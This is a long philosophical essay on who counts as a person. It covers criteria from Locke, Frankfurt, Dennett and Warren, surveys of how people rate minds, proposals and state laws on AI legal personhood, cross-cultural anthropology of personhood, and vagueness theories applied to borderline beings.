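Members can still care about what they achieve together. Lovett and Riedener think that people benefit from taking part in a group that acts successfully, and that this explains why breaking a promise to a university is wrong even though the university itself can't be wronged. In the warehouse case, suppose the building is worth 1 to each member directly and another 0.4 as a shared achievement. The members' total is then 14, against 13 for the neighbours. The extra 0.4 isn't double counting, because each member actually gains it. A worker who takes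 part unwillingly would not gain it, and registering more companies would not create more of it. The neighbours' satisfaction in a successful campaign would also have to count.

Counting the firm in place of its members also avoids the duplication, but it hides disagreement. If four of the ten members secretly side with the neighbours, the real division is 17 to 6, but counting the firm as ten people gives 13 to 10. The judges who award damages that none of them supports are a more extreme case. A third option is to give each person a fixed weight of 1 to divide between their private wishes and the groups they belong to. The ten members' total could then never exceed 10, however many companies they set up.

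If a group were conscious, counting it alongside its members would not be double counting, just as counting both a mother and her child is not. Its effect on the total would depend on how subjects are weighted. If every subject counted equally, a conscious United States would hardly change a total that already included more than 300 million Americans. If weight depended on how much information a subject processes, it might outweigh any single American by a very large factor.

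## Criteria of personhood and whether they coincide

Counting only people, as in the warehouse dispute, still requires a rule for who is a person. Philosophers have proposed several rules, which all include healthy adults but differ on newborns, patients with advanced dementia, animals and machines.

### Criteria based on the mind

In the 1690s, John Locke described a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same being at different times and places. On this account, you are the same person as the child in an old photograph if you are conscious of that child's actions as your own. Locke thought "person" was a term for assigning praise and blame, and that it applied only to beings that can understand a law and be happy or miserable.

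Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons care about which of their desires move them. Two addicts might both crave a drug and also want to abstain. One hopes to act on the desire to abstain, while the other doesn't mind which desire he acts on. Frankfurt called the first addict's hope a second-order volition, and called beings without any such volitions wantons. Wanting to have a desire isn't enough, because someone might want to know what a craving for heroin feels like without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt thought that all nonhuman animals and small children were wantons.

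Dennett's 1976 essay *Conditions of Personhood* sets out six conditions:

1. The being is rational.
2. We can attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to it.
3. Others take a certain stance towards it.
4. It can take the same stance towards others.
5. It can communicate in language.
6. It is conscious in a special way, which Dennett takes to be self-consciousness.

Dennett's first three conditions of personhood depend on one another, because they amount to being a suitable target for the intentional stance. He thinks even a potted ivy growing towards the light meets them to a tiny degree. The later conditions build on the earlier ones.

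The fourth condition requires beliefs or desires about somebody else's beliefs or desires. One of Dennett's correspondents was sitting in the only chair his dog was allowed to sleep in. The dog scratched at the front door, and when he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She seemed to want him to believe that she wanted to go out. But Dennett points out that she may only have learned that scratching makes him walk to the door.

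Communicating in language requires more, because a speaker usually intends the listener to recognise what the speaker is trying to do. The sixth condition requires a being to treat itself as it would another person, by asking for its own reasons and trying to change its own mind. Frankfurt's first addict does this when he tries to talk himself out of a craving.

Dennett argues that a person must meet all six conditions, but he denies that meeting them is enough. He thinks the concept of a person describes an ideal that real beings only approximate. If we applied the conditions strictly, nobody would qualify, and any lower standard would be arbitrary. Young replies in *On Dennett's Conditions of Personhood* that the concept may be too broad in one sense and too narrow in another.

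Mary Anne Warren proposed a more flexible list in a 1973 paper on abortion. Her five traits are consciousness (especially the ability to feel pain), reasoning, self-motivated activity, the ability to communicate about indefinitely many topics, and self-awareness. She thought the first two might be enough for personhood, but that a being with none of the five was certainly not a person. She accepted that a newborn was probably not a person, but gave other reasons against killing one, such as that other people would want to care for it.

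### Criteria based on species, care and law

Some people think that being human is what makes a being a person. This criterion is easy to apply, but it excludes any being from another planet, however similar its mind is to ours. Dennett thinks that being human and being a person seem to coincide only because humans are the only persons we have met.

Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, bases moral standing on human relationships rather than on a list of mental abilities. She relies above all on the fact that every human being is some mother's child, whom somebody had to care for.

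Legal personhood is a status that a legal system confers. The legal theorist Visa Kurki treats it as a cluster of separate elements. Some are passive, such as protection from harm, and others are active, such as making contracts and being liable for breaking them. A baby has many of the passive elements and hardly any of the active ones.

### Where the criteria disagree

The table applies the criteria to six cases. A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks over a long period and keeps records as it goes. The entries for the animal, the company and the machine are rough judgements, and other readers of Locke or Warren might fill some of them in differently.

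| Criterion | Healthy adult | Newborn | Advanced dementia | Chimpanzee | Corporation | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locke: self-consciousness over time | Yes | No | Mostly lost | Doubtful | No | Has records of its past, but consciousness unknown |
| Frankfurt: wants about its own wants | Yes | No | Probably not | No, according to Frankfurt | Arguably, if it can reform its own aims | Disputed |
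| Dennett: six conditions | Close to all six | First three, weakly | First three, sometimes more | First three, perhaps the fourth | First five, through its staff | First five to some degree, sixth disputed |
| Warren: five traits | All five | One | One or two | Three or four | Three, without consciousness | Two or three, consciousness unknown |
| Species | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kittay: human relationships | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
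| Legal status | Yes | Yes, with few duties | Yes, often with a guardian | Almost nowhere | Yes | No |

Criteria of personhood disagree most about newborns and dementia patients. If personhood depends on present mental abilities, both fall short, and a chimpanzee has a better claim than either. Counting the newborn as a person but not the chimpanzee requires another criterion, such as the newborn's species, parents or future. Future abilities don't help the dementia patient, so anyone who thinks both are persons because of their minds has to count past abilities as well.

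The corporation splits the criteria differently, since on List's view it can be responsible for what it does without mattering for its own sake.

Language models have made Dennett's fifth condition less useful for distinguishing humans from everything else. In 1976 he argued that programmers didn't really communicate with computers, because a Fortran program works whether or not the machine recognises what the programmer intends. He allowed that later computers might be different. A modern chatbot often has to work out what a user means from a vague or badly worded request, so there is a fair case that it meets this condition, whether or not it meets the sixth.

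### One cluster, held together by human biology

The philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds suits concepts like personhood. Many kinds have no feature that every member shares. According to Boyd, such a kind is still natural if some mechanism keeps its typical features together. Members of a species, for example, resemble one another because they inherit similar genes, develop in similar ways and breed with each other. An individual can lack some of the typical features and still belong, and there may be animals whose membership is unclear.

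Human development plausibly explains why the features in Locke's and Warren's criteria occur together. Nearly every child who grows up among people comes, over several years, to feel embarrassment, speak, remember their own past, understand other people's beliefs and regret some of their own desires. This development depends partly on care. Deaf children who learn sign language late, for example, often take years longer than other children to understand that somebody can hold a false belief. So the caring relationships in Kittay's account help to explain the pattern too.

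If human development is what makes the criteria of personhood occur together, they should coincide in beings that have gone through it and not in others. The table roughly fits this prediction. In 1990, someone who heard a fluent stranger on the telephone could infer that the speaker had a body, a childhood, a capacity for pain and a legal name. Each feature was good evidence for the others, which is the redundancy that a natural latent requires. Today the voice might belong to a program, so we can no longer infer the rest from the speech. Chimpanzees feel pain and solve problems without having language, and companies have legal duties without feeling anything.

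"Person" is therefore a good candidate for a natural abstraction among minds that study humans, but that doesn't resolve the hard cases. Boyd's account explains why the features occur together, and it places a newborn in the same biological kind as its parents. It doesn't settle whether we value that kind or the features it usually produces, a choice we have never had to make for most adults because they have both.

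### How people rate minds

Surveys can show which features people themselves treat as belonging together. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 completed online surveys from 2,040 people, whose average age was 30. The most common respondent was a white, unmarried, Christian woman with some college education. The surveys covered 13 characters:

- seven living humans, namely a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent
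- a frog, a pet dog and a chimpanzee
- a dead woman, God, and a sociable robot called Kismet

Each survey compared all 78 pairs of characters on one question, such as which was more able to feel pain. Eighteen of the questions concerned mental capacities. The researchers then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying scales that can reproduce the pattern in many ratings, and found two. Experience, which includes hunger, fear, pain and joy, accounted for 88 percent of the variance. Agency, which includes self-control, memory, planning and morality, accounted for 8 percent. God scored high on Agency and low on Experience.

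The second scale is justified, even though it explains only eight percent of the variance, because the two scales predicted different moral judgements. How much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated 0.82 with Agency and 0.22 with Experience. How painful it would be to harm the character correlated 0.85 with Experience and 0.26 with Agency. People seem to use one set of features to decide who is responsible and another to decide whom to protect, much as Kurki separates active from passive legal personhood. A newborn mainly has the features that call for protection, and a company mainly has those that make it responsible.

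This result may depend on the choice of characters, since the analysis used averages for only 13, and God and a robot are unusual. *Expanding the Mind Club*, a conference abstract, reports three studies with 270 participants and 40 entities, in which a single dimension explained 82 to 84 percent of the variance.

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, thought the question itself was the problem. Gray and colleagues' participants compared many characters on one capacity, so their answers showed how people rank beings, and not which capacities people think go together. Weisman and colleagues instead asked each American adult to rate one character on 40 capacities. In their first study, 200 people rated a beetle and 205 rated a robot. They chose these characters because people disagree about what beetles and robots can do, and wherever people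 disagree, it is possible to see which capacities they grant or deny together. A repeat with 406 people, a third study in which 200 people rated both characters, and a fourth in which 431 people each rated one of 21 entities all gave the same three factors:

- Body, with hunger, pain, tiredness and fear, explained about 35 to 40 percent of the variance.
- Heart, with embarrassment, pride, guilt and telling right from wrong, explained 26 to 31 percent.
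- Mind, with remembering, seeing, communicating and working towards a goal, explained 16 to 20 percent.

Each of Weisman and colleagues' factors mixes capacities from both of Gray and colleagues' factors. When Weisman and colleagues used Gray and colleagues' method, they reproduced the earlier result, even with all 40 capacities. They suggest that people organise minds in one way and mental capacities in another. This reasonably reconciles the findings, but it means the surveys only weakly support any single concept of a person, because the structure depends on what people are asked to compare. Both surveys also drew mainly on Americans' concepts, and people in other cultures may divide up the mind differently.

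### Personhood as a bundle of obligations

If the features of personhood do not always occur together outside the human case, we could stop looking for one criterion. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) recommend this for AI in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They treat personhood as a set of obligations that a community attaches to an entity it can identify and address. These include the entity's obligations to others and people's obligations to it. They think a society can assign these obligations separately, so an AI could be liable to penalties without having a vote, and could sign contracts without anybody deciding whether it is conscious.

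The law can treat nonhuman things as having obligations or as being owed them. A ship mainly has obligations to others. Under maritime law, a court can arrest it and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, because the owners may be abroad or hidden behind other companies. The Whanganui River is mainly owed obligations. New Zealand made it a legal person in 2017, in recognition of its place as an ancestor of the local Māori people.

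Leibo and colleagues extend the legal treatment of ships to an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If the AI harms someone, a court could seize its money. They also imagine a family that comes to see an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries as an ancestor they ought to look after.

The proposal is convincing about liability, where we mostly want a workable rule, but less convincing about who matters morally. Leibo and colleagues say that personhood is always a collective decision. If so, a community that refused to recognise some human beings as persons might be choosing badly but would not be getting any fact wrong, which many people would dispute.

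In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) keep the traditional division between natural persons, who have rights because of what they are, and juristic persons such as companies, whose rights are a practical convenience. They argue that to be a natural person, an AI would need a unified conscious life that lasts over time and contains real happiness and suffering. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would probably lack a single enduring subject, because one system can run as a swarm of copies. They also oppose making AIs juristic persons, because they expect this to lead step by step to machine-run corporations that disempower people.

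Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank raises an economic problem with legal personhood for AI entities (abstract reproduced in Solum 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*). Legal personhood usually limits what an owner can lose, and AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Suppose a business must hold £1 million against possible harm, and its owner splits it into 100 AI entities with £10,000 each. If one of them causes £500,000 of damage, the victim can recover only £10,000. Many of the entities may also run on the same model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once. Leibo and colleagues' ship does not have this problem because ships are expensive to build.

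### Laws that deny AI systems personhood

By November 2026, at least four American states had laws against AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024), and Tennessee has since joined them. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids courts and other government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence. The ban also covers nonhuman animals, plants, bodies of water, land and the weather. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals' legal rights, has challenged the law in court as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). The case was still pending in June 2026.

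Tennessee's law became Public Chapter 781 in April 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The original bill defined a natural person as a living member of *Homo sapiens*, according to LegiList's *SB 837*. The Senate replaced this definition with a statement that "person" does not include artificial intelligence, software or machines, so legislators could agree on the exclusion without agreeing on what a person is.

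Other proposals go further. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or running a company, according to the official summary in Strohacker (2025), *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would also declare them nonsentient for all purposes under state law. Oklahoma's House passed a bill against AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. That bill seems to have stalled, judging by a June report that the state had almost no AI laws (High Plains Public Radio, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). A Kentucky legislator has requested a similar bill for 2027.

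A legislature can decide who has legal status, but it can't decide by vote whether a system is sentient. The Regulatory Review criticises these laws and bills for lacking an expiry date and a procedure for reconsidering them if the science changes. It suggests that such laws should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them.

*Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that Idaho and Utah deny personhood to AI but have passed laws declaring embryos to be people. One argument for embryo personhood is that an embryo has the potential to become a person, and some people predict the same of AI. Species membership would explain why the two states treat embryos and AI differently, but not why they also recognise companies as legal persons.

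## Who counts as a person in different cultures

Societies that had little contact with one another are a better test of whether "person" is a natural abstraction than American legislators who disagree about embryos, because the legislators share a language, a legal tradition and decades of public argument. If every mind would form the concept, these societies should all have arrived at roughly the same one.

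Anthropologists have reported large differences between cultures in who counts as a person. Societies may differ about which beings have minds, which have standing (so that others owe them something for their own sake), and what a person consists of. A society's answer to one of these questions doesn't settle its answers to the others. For example, slaveholders who gave orders to enslaved people and punished them for crimes plainly took them to have minds, yet denied them standing.

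### Thunder, bears and some of the stones

The anthropologist A. Irving Hallowell worked with the Ojibwa of the Berens River in Canada during the 1930s. In *Ojibwa Ontology, Behavior, and World View* (1960), he argues that their concept of a person included many beings other than humans. The Ojibwa used the word "grandfather" for old men, the sun and the powerful beings in their myths. Both human and nonhuman grandfathers could give a younger person blessings and impose taboos.

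One man told Hallowell about sitting in a tent with an old couple during a thunderstorm. After a clap of thunder, the husband asked his wife whether she had heard what was said, and she replied that she hadn't caught it. Another man, Birchstick, missed a shot at a bear, which then charged him. He held it off with the butt of his gun. His father had taught him that bears understand what people tell them, so he told it to go away if it wanted to live, and it left.

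The Ojibwa saw only some things as persons. Their grammar puts stones in the same class as people and animals, so Hallowell asked an old man whether all the stones around them were alive. The man thought for a long time and answered, "No! But some are." He had once seen a large stone roll along behind his father, who was leading a ceremony. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, the Yukaghir of Siberia, who are also animists, regard their stones and skis as "not people".

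Hallowell concluded that an Ojibwa person has a lasting inner part, on which awareness, will, memory and speech depend, and an outward form that can change. These traits are close to the ones Locke and Warren chose, so an Ojibwa hunter and a meteorologist could largely agree about what a person is. They would disagree mainly about a fact, whether thunder is someone speaking.

The Ojibwa treated claims about Thunder Birds as open to doubt. When a boy of about twelve said he had seen one lying on the rocks, his elders were sceptical. They accepted his story after a man who had dreamed of a Thunder Bird confirmed the description. The elders were trying to find out what the boy had seen, although a meteorologist wouldn't accept a dream as evidence.

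### What a person consists of

The French scholar Marcel Mauss started the comparative study of personhood with a 1938 essay based on other people's fieldwork. Luhrmann (2021), in *Mind*, summarises his examples. Among the Zuni of the American Southwest, a person was above all the holder of a name and a role in a clan, which someone else would hold later. Among the Kwakiutl of the Pacific coast, every stage of life had its own title, and dancers represented many of these with masks. Mauss thought that even Europeans did not define people mainly by their private thoughts and feelings until the nineteenth century. But he also held that everyone has always been aware of their own body and individuality, so in his view societies build different concepts of the person on a shared experience.

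In *The Gender of the Gift* (1988), Marilyn Strathern, a British anthropologist who had worked around Mount Hagen in Papua New Guinea, argued that Melanesians think of a person as a composite of relationships. She called such a person a "dividual", a word anthropologists had already used for similar ideas in India. In her account, a child contains what the mother's and father's relatives have each contributed, including food and care. When the father's relatives give pigs or shells to the mother's relatives, they acknowledge the part of the child that came from the mother's side.

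This view changes who has a claim when something happens to a person, but not who counts as a person. If somebody kills a young man, his mother's relatives have lost something of their own, so a settlement that pays only his father's clan still leaves a debt to them.

The Wari' of Rondônia, in western Brazil, think a person is still being formed after birth. Beth Conklin and Lynn Morgan (1996) compared them with North Americans, who tend to look for one biological moment at which a person begins. The Wari' think other people's bodily fluids form a baby's flesh and blood, first in the womb and then through breast milk. They describe a baby in its first six weeks or so as "still being made" and compare it to unripe fruit. In their view, relationships build a person gradually, so losing them can make someone less of a person.

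### When a child becomes a person

For *Babies Aren't Persons* (2013), the anthropologist David Lancy collected more than 200 cases from every region of the world, dating from the Mesolithic to the present. He found that most societies, like the Wari', regard infants, and sometimes older children, as not yet persons. The Nankani of West Africa, for example, wait to be sure that a newborn is human and not a spirit.

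Lancy explains this mainly by the risks of infancy. In the societies for which he has figures, between a fifth and a half of children died before age five, and childbirth endangered the mother too. Families protected themselves by not getting attached too early. If he is right, these societies are similar because they faced the same danger, and we should expect babies to be counted as persons earlier as more of them survive. Some of his evidence is indirect, however. Mothers who seldom talk to their babies may be busy rather than doubtful that the babies are persons.

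The Beng of Côte d'Ivoire can credit a baby with far more understanding than most Europeans would. In Penn Museum's *Babies as Ancestors, Babies as Spirits*, the anthropologist Alma Gottlieb recalls reciting an English nursery rhyme to a friend's infant daughter, then laughing at herself because the child couldn't understand it. The mother took offence and explained that babies are reincarnated ancestors and that everybody in the afterlife speaks every language. The mother and Gottlieb disagreed about what the baby knew, whereas the Wari' could agree with a paediatrician about everything a newborn can do and still consider it unfinished.

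### Whether personhood is earned

In a 1984 essay on African traditional thought, the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued that people become persons over time, by taking part in a community and meeting their obligations to it, and that they can do this well, badly or not at all. He pointed out that English speakers may call a baby "it" but not an adult, and that many African societies mourn older people elaborately and small children hardly at all.

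Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian philosopher, replied in 1992 that Menkiti had confused being a person with being an admirable one. Akan speakers in Ghana call someone cruel or selfish "not a person" to criticise his conduct, and the criticism only makes sense if he is a person. Gyekye attributed the subdued mourning to an Akan belief that too much grief for a dead child can make the mother infertile, so the restraint doesn't show that the child mattered less. The pronoun is also weak evidence, because Akan uses the same one for babies and adults.

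Gyekye's argument seems stronger to me, because his distinction explains the insult and Menkiti's evidence about mourning has another explanation. Their dispute also matters for rights. For Menkiti, a person's duties to the community come first and rights come second. For Gyekye, every human being has worth from the start, so a community that denied somebody's basic rights would be making a mistake. He accepted that people have to achieve good character and social position, but denied that they have to achieve personhood.

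### What five societies have in common

The strongest evidence for a shared core comes from a 2021 study led by Kara Weisman, whose earlier surveys had found that Americans group mental capacities under body, heart and mind. Her team asked the same kinds of questions of 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. According to UMass Amherst, the questions concerned objects, animals and spiritual beings, including a rock, a mobile phone, a beetle, a child and a ghost. The team asked, for example, whether a beetle can get hungry, remember things or feel love.

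As in the American surveys, the researchers used factor analysis to see which abilities people attributed together. In all five countries, for both adults and children, abilities such as thinking and remembering formed a separate group from bodily sensations such as hunger and pain.

People varied much more in how they classified feelings towards others, such as love and guilt. Depending on the country, they grouped these feelings with the body, with the mind or separately from both. Children were most like the adults around them in separating mind from body, and least like them in where they placed emotions. This suggests that children may be predisposed to separate mind from body but have to learn from their society where emotions belong.

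The study gives some evidence that people in the five societies organise mental abilities in a similar way, but not that they agree about which beings have them. It gives even less evidence about moral standing, because two people can agree that a beetle feels hunger but not love and still disagree about whether it is wrong to step on it. The five societies are also not isolated from one another, and the project behind the study, which Luhrmann directed, worked with charismatic Christian churches in all five countries.

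### Doctrine and everyday thought

Some critics think that ethnographers have exaggerated cultural differences by treating a doctrine as the concept everybody uses. Rita Astuti tested this among the Vezo of Madagascar, who say that children come to resemble the adults who care for them. Luhrmann reports that Astuti told Vezo adults a story in which bandits attack a couple with a baby, and another couple finds the baby in the bush and raises her. The adults expected the child to look like her birth parents but to share the opinions of the couple who raised her. They distinguished what a child inherits from what she learns, although they didn't usually talk that way.

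In *"Think" and "believe" across cultures*, Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann found that people in the same five countries as Weisman's study use different words for factual and religious beliefs, much as English speakers "think" that a shop is open but "believe" in God. Someone who tells an anthropologist that the dead are still present may therefore not believe it in the way they believe that it is raining. In 1998 Edward LiPuma, another anthropologist of Melanesia, criticised Strathern's contrast on different grounds, arguing that people everywhere see one another both as separate individuals and as products of their relationships, and that societies differ in which they emphasise.

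Defenders of the ethnography can reply that doctrines affect what people do. The Vezo don't give birth parents exclusive rights over a child, and nothing in Astuti's experiment suggests that they privately believe in such rights. Luhrmann also describes Pacific societies in which people say nobody can know what someone else is thinking. Children there are slower than American children to pass the standard tests of whether they understand that someone else has a false belief, but quicker to learn that people can hide their feelings.

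Experiments can also mislead. In 1979 C. R. Hallpike reported that adults in a Melanesian village said the amount of water changed when he poured it from a tall glass into a wide one, and he concluded that they reasoned like small children. Luhrmann suggests that such tasks depend on Western assumptions about what it means when an adult asks a question. In *The Minds of God(s) and Humans* (2019), Willard and McNamara found that Fijians' answers connected mental capacities less strongly than North Americans' did, but they could not tell whether Fijians think differently or were less used to questionnaires.

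The best evidence is probably behavior that nobody staged for a researcher, such as the old man in the tent asking what the thunder had said. By that standard, Hallowell's account is better supported than one that relies mainly on myths.

### Natural for any mind, or for any mind that studies people

"Person", in the sense of a being with standing, does not seem to be a concept that every mind would form. Human societies share a biology and much of their way of life, yet they disagree about whether newborns are persons, and have not even agreed about healthy adults. Luhrmann points out that people once had to show full rationality to count as fully human, and that many thought women and people of other skin colours incapable of it. Better knowledge removes one reason for that exclusion, which rested partly on a factual mistake, but it won't settle when a Wari' baby becomes a person.

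It is harder to say whether any mind would form the concept of a being that thinks and feels. We would expect the five-society results if mental abilities really do come in groups. But every participant was human, so the results may reflect an inherited human way of thinking about minds, much as chicks and infants may have inherited the same tendency to notice self-propelled things.

The weaker claim, that any mind that studied humans would arrive at the concept of a person, holds up well if "person" means a being with a mind. If it means a being with a certain standing, an observer would find different rules in different societies' funerals, naming ceremonies and compensation payments. Further study of these practices would not tell the observer which society's rules to apply to a baby whose parents came from two of them.

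### One river, two conceptions

New Zealand had to write a single law for two conceptions of personhood. The Whanganui iwi, the Māori people of the Whanganui River, had long objected to the Crown taking control of the river, removing its minerals and diverting its headwaters for hydroelectric power. Parliament settled their claims in the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, which made the river a legal person.

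The Act deals with the two conceptions in different sections. In section 12, Parliament recognised Te Awa Tupua, the river from the mountains to the sea, as "an indivisible and living whole" with physical and metaphysical elements. In section 14, it declared Te Awa Tupua a legal person with rights, duties and liabilities. Community Law, a New Zealand legal guide, compares this status to that of a registered company and explains that its purpose is to let iwi protect their ancestors. A minister could support section 14 while seeing the river as just water, because English law had never required a legal person to be alive. The iwi's own understanding of the river did not depend on section 14.

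Neither section attributes thoughts or speech to the river. Two people act and speak for it, one nominated by the iwi with interests in the river and the other on behalf of the Crown. Section 13 adds a set of values, including the saying "I am the River and the River is me". The saying is about what the people are made of as much as what the river does, so it is closer to Strathern's composite persons than to Hallowell's thunder.

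The Act's practical effects are limited. It leaves existing private property rights in the river and rights to its water unchanged unless it expressly provides otherwise. Some critics say that legal personhood let the Crown avoid the question of who should hold power over the river. Still, officials who make certain decisions affecting the river must recognise and provide for its status, whatever they personally believe it is. The conceptions of the river as a legal person and as an ancestor would be harder to reconcile if somebody damaged it beyond repair, because a payment into its fund could settle a company's loss, but few people would accept one as settling the death of an ancestor.

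## Borderline persons and how they change what is being valued

People who agree on a criterion of personhood can still meet a being that neither clearly meets nor clearly fails it, and more facts may not settle the question. Doctors could know everything about the brain of a patient with dementia and still be unable to say whether she is self-conscious in Locke's sense. A system that promotes the welfare of persons has to decide how to treat her, and if there are many beings like her, its choice can change what it promotes overall.

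### A line that no single step crosses

Borderline cases lead to the sorites paradox, which takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. The philosopher Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, gives a version about a zygote (a fertilised egg) that grows in an artificial incubator:

1. It is permissible to end the life of the single-cell zygote rather than the life of a cat.
2. If this is permissible at one moment, it is still permissible after another millisecond of development.
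3. The zygote develops continuously into a three-year-old child.

It follows that we may kill a three-year-old rather than a cat, which nobody accepts. Rejecting the second premise, which looks like the weak one, seems to mean that killing becomes wrong at one particular millisecond out of almost 120 billion, when a few more strands of protein bind together.

Progressive dementia gives a similar series. If one more day never turns a person into a non-person, a patient who is a person at her diagnosis is still one at the last stage, even if personhood requires self-consciousness. The same reasoning applied backwards from the last stage implies that she was never a person.

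A being can also be borderline because it meets some criteria and not others, rather than because it is partway along a scale. Dougherty describes Jones, who has some of the abilities that make people morally responsible but lacks others. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, discusses a related example from David Papineau. Suppose a community had a word for whale oil, and traders then introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked the same. Whether the old word covers the new product depends on whether the word referred to a substance or to a use, and perhaps nothing ever settled that. A newborn is a similarly hard case, because it meets some criteria of personhood but not others.

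### Two policies

Suppose a population has 100 clear persons and 400 borderline beings. Policy A gives each clear person a welfare of 10 and the borderline beings nothing. Policy B gives each clear person 7 and each borderline being 2. A system has to choose the policy with the larger total welfare of persons.

Policy A scores 1,000. Policy B scores 700 from the clear persons, plus whatever the other 800 units of welfare count for. If each borderline being counts as a fraction *w* of a person, then

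score of B = 700 + 800*w*

and B wins when *w* is above 0.375. If each being either counts fully or doesn't count at all, B wins when more than 150 of the 400 count. Many philosophers reject the idea of simply adding up welfare, but the sum makes it easy to see what the border does.

### Four accounts of vagueness

According to epistemicism, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends, every being either is a person or isn't, with a sharp line between the two. The line's exact position depends on tiny details of how people use the word "person", and we can't trace these precisely enough to find it. On this view, one millisecond in Dougherty's series makes the difference, but we will never know which.

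On this account, one of the two policies is better unless exactly 150 of the borderline beings count, and the system can treat the line like any other unknown fact. It chooses B if the expected number of borderline beings who count is above 150. Suppose all 400 are at the same stage of development, with a 40 percent chance that the line includes them. The expected number is then 160, so B has an expected score of 1,020 and the system chooses it, despite a 60 percent chance that B is the worse policy.

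Supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in a 1975 paper, holds that our use of a word rules out some lines for where it applies and leaves many others acceptable. A line that counted a fetus as a person at five months but not at six would be unacceptable. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) calls the acceptable lines sharpenings. A statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them, definitely false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise unsettled. It is definitely true that some millisecond makes the difference, because every sharpening puts the change somewhere, but this is not definitely true of any particular millisecond.

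If every sharpening counts at least 200 of the 400 beings, B is definitely better. If some count 50 and others 300, it is unsettled which policy is better. The system can't average over the possibilities as it did before, because there is no hidden fact for the probabilities to be about.

Dorothy Edgington argues that a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1, and that these degrees combine much as probabilities do. On this view, each step in a sorites argument is almost completely true, but the small shortfalls add up over billions of steps, so the conclusion can be completely false.

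The degree to which "this being is a person" is true need not be how much the being's welfare counts. If we use the degrees as weights, beings who are persons to degree 0.5 give B a score of 1,100. We could instead ask how true it is that B is better, and the two methods can conflict. Williams measures a statement's degree of truth by the share of sharpenings on which it is true. Suppose 40 percent of sharpenings include all 400 beings and the rest include none. Each being is then a person to degree 0.4, and the weighted total favours B by 1,020 to 1,000. But "A is better" is true to degree 0.6, and "B is better" only to degree 0.4.

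If vagueness exists in the world itself, as Dougherty explains the view, an all-knowing speaker of a perfectly precise language would still find it unsettled whether some beings are persons. Such a language would be too precise to describe everything there is. Keil (2013), in *Introduction*, reports that Russell, Dummett and Lewis, among others, argued that the idea of vagueness in the world is unintelligible, and that a growing minority has recently tried to make sense of it. *How Barnes and Williams have failed to present an intelligible ontic theory* (2015) objects to one such attempt on the grounds that its possible worlds are only sets of sentences, so philosophers who think all vagueness comes from language could accept everything in the theory.

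The choice between A and B may be as unsettled as it was for Fine. The accounts differ on what a parliament does when it passes a precise definition of "person". If the vagueness comes from language, the parliament has picked one of several acceptable meanings and has overlooked nothing. If the vagueness is in the world, the definition draws a line where there isn't one. This last account fits natural abstraction best, because a mind that had never heard the word "person" could still find the same grey area. Williamson's line depends on how humans talk, so such a mind would have no reason to draw it in the same place.

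### When the vague word is a moral one

Moral words cause trouble for any account on which usage decides where a word's boundary lies. Dougherty describes a challenge that Schoenfield raises in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (2016). Suppose you are unsure whether an act is wrong because it seems to be a borderline case. A linguistic anthropologist then tells you that, on closer study, your community's conventions for the word "wrong" clearly cover it. It seems odd for this to settle what you ought to do. Schoenfield concludes that people who believe in both moral facts and borderline moral cases should accept that the vagueness is in the world.

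One reply is that the anthropologist could never report this about a true borderline case, because usage leaves such cases open. This protects Fine's account, on which our usage doesn't pick out one line, but not Williamson's, on which usage does fix the line, however hard it is to discover.

A sharp line causes other problems in ethics. Dougherty points out that it would make it permissible to end the life of one embryo and impermissible to end the life of another that differs only microscopically in development. We normally think the difference between permissible and impermissible killing is enormous, but if so little can separate them, we may come to think it matters less. Some philosophers also object that a moral fact nobody can know can't guide anyone. Hawthorne (2022) argues in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* that recent objections of this kind fail. People do act sensibly on unknown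 facts by using probabilities, but it is hard to say how anyone would arrive at a probability of, say, 40 percent here, since no observation of an embryo bears on where the line is.

Dougherty also considers whether moral words might work like names for natural kinds. According to one theory, a word refers to the most natural group that roughly fits our use of it, even if we sometimes apply it wrongly. "Green" refers to green things, not to things that are green if observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. If there were one most natural group of persons, it would settle the hard cases whatever people said about them. But if several groups are about equally natural, it is unsettled which one the word refers to. The competing criteria of personhood suggest that there are several such groups. Steiner's worry about human values therefore also applies to the question of who counts as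 human.

### Borderline consciousness

Schwitzgebel argues that consciousness probably doesn't offer a sharp line, although it may seem that there either is or isn't something it is like to be a certain embryo. There are only four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp boundary, or some cases are indeterminate.

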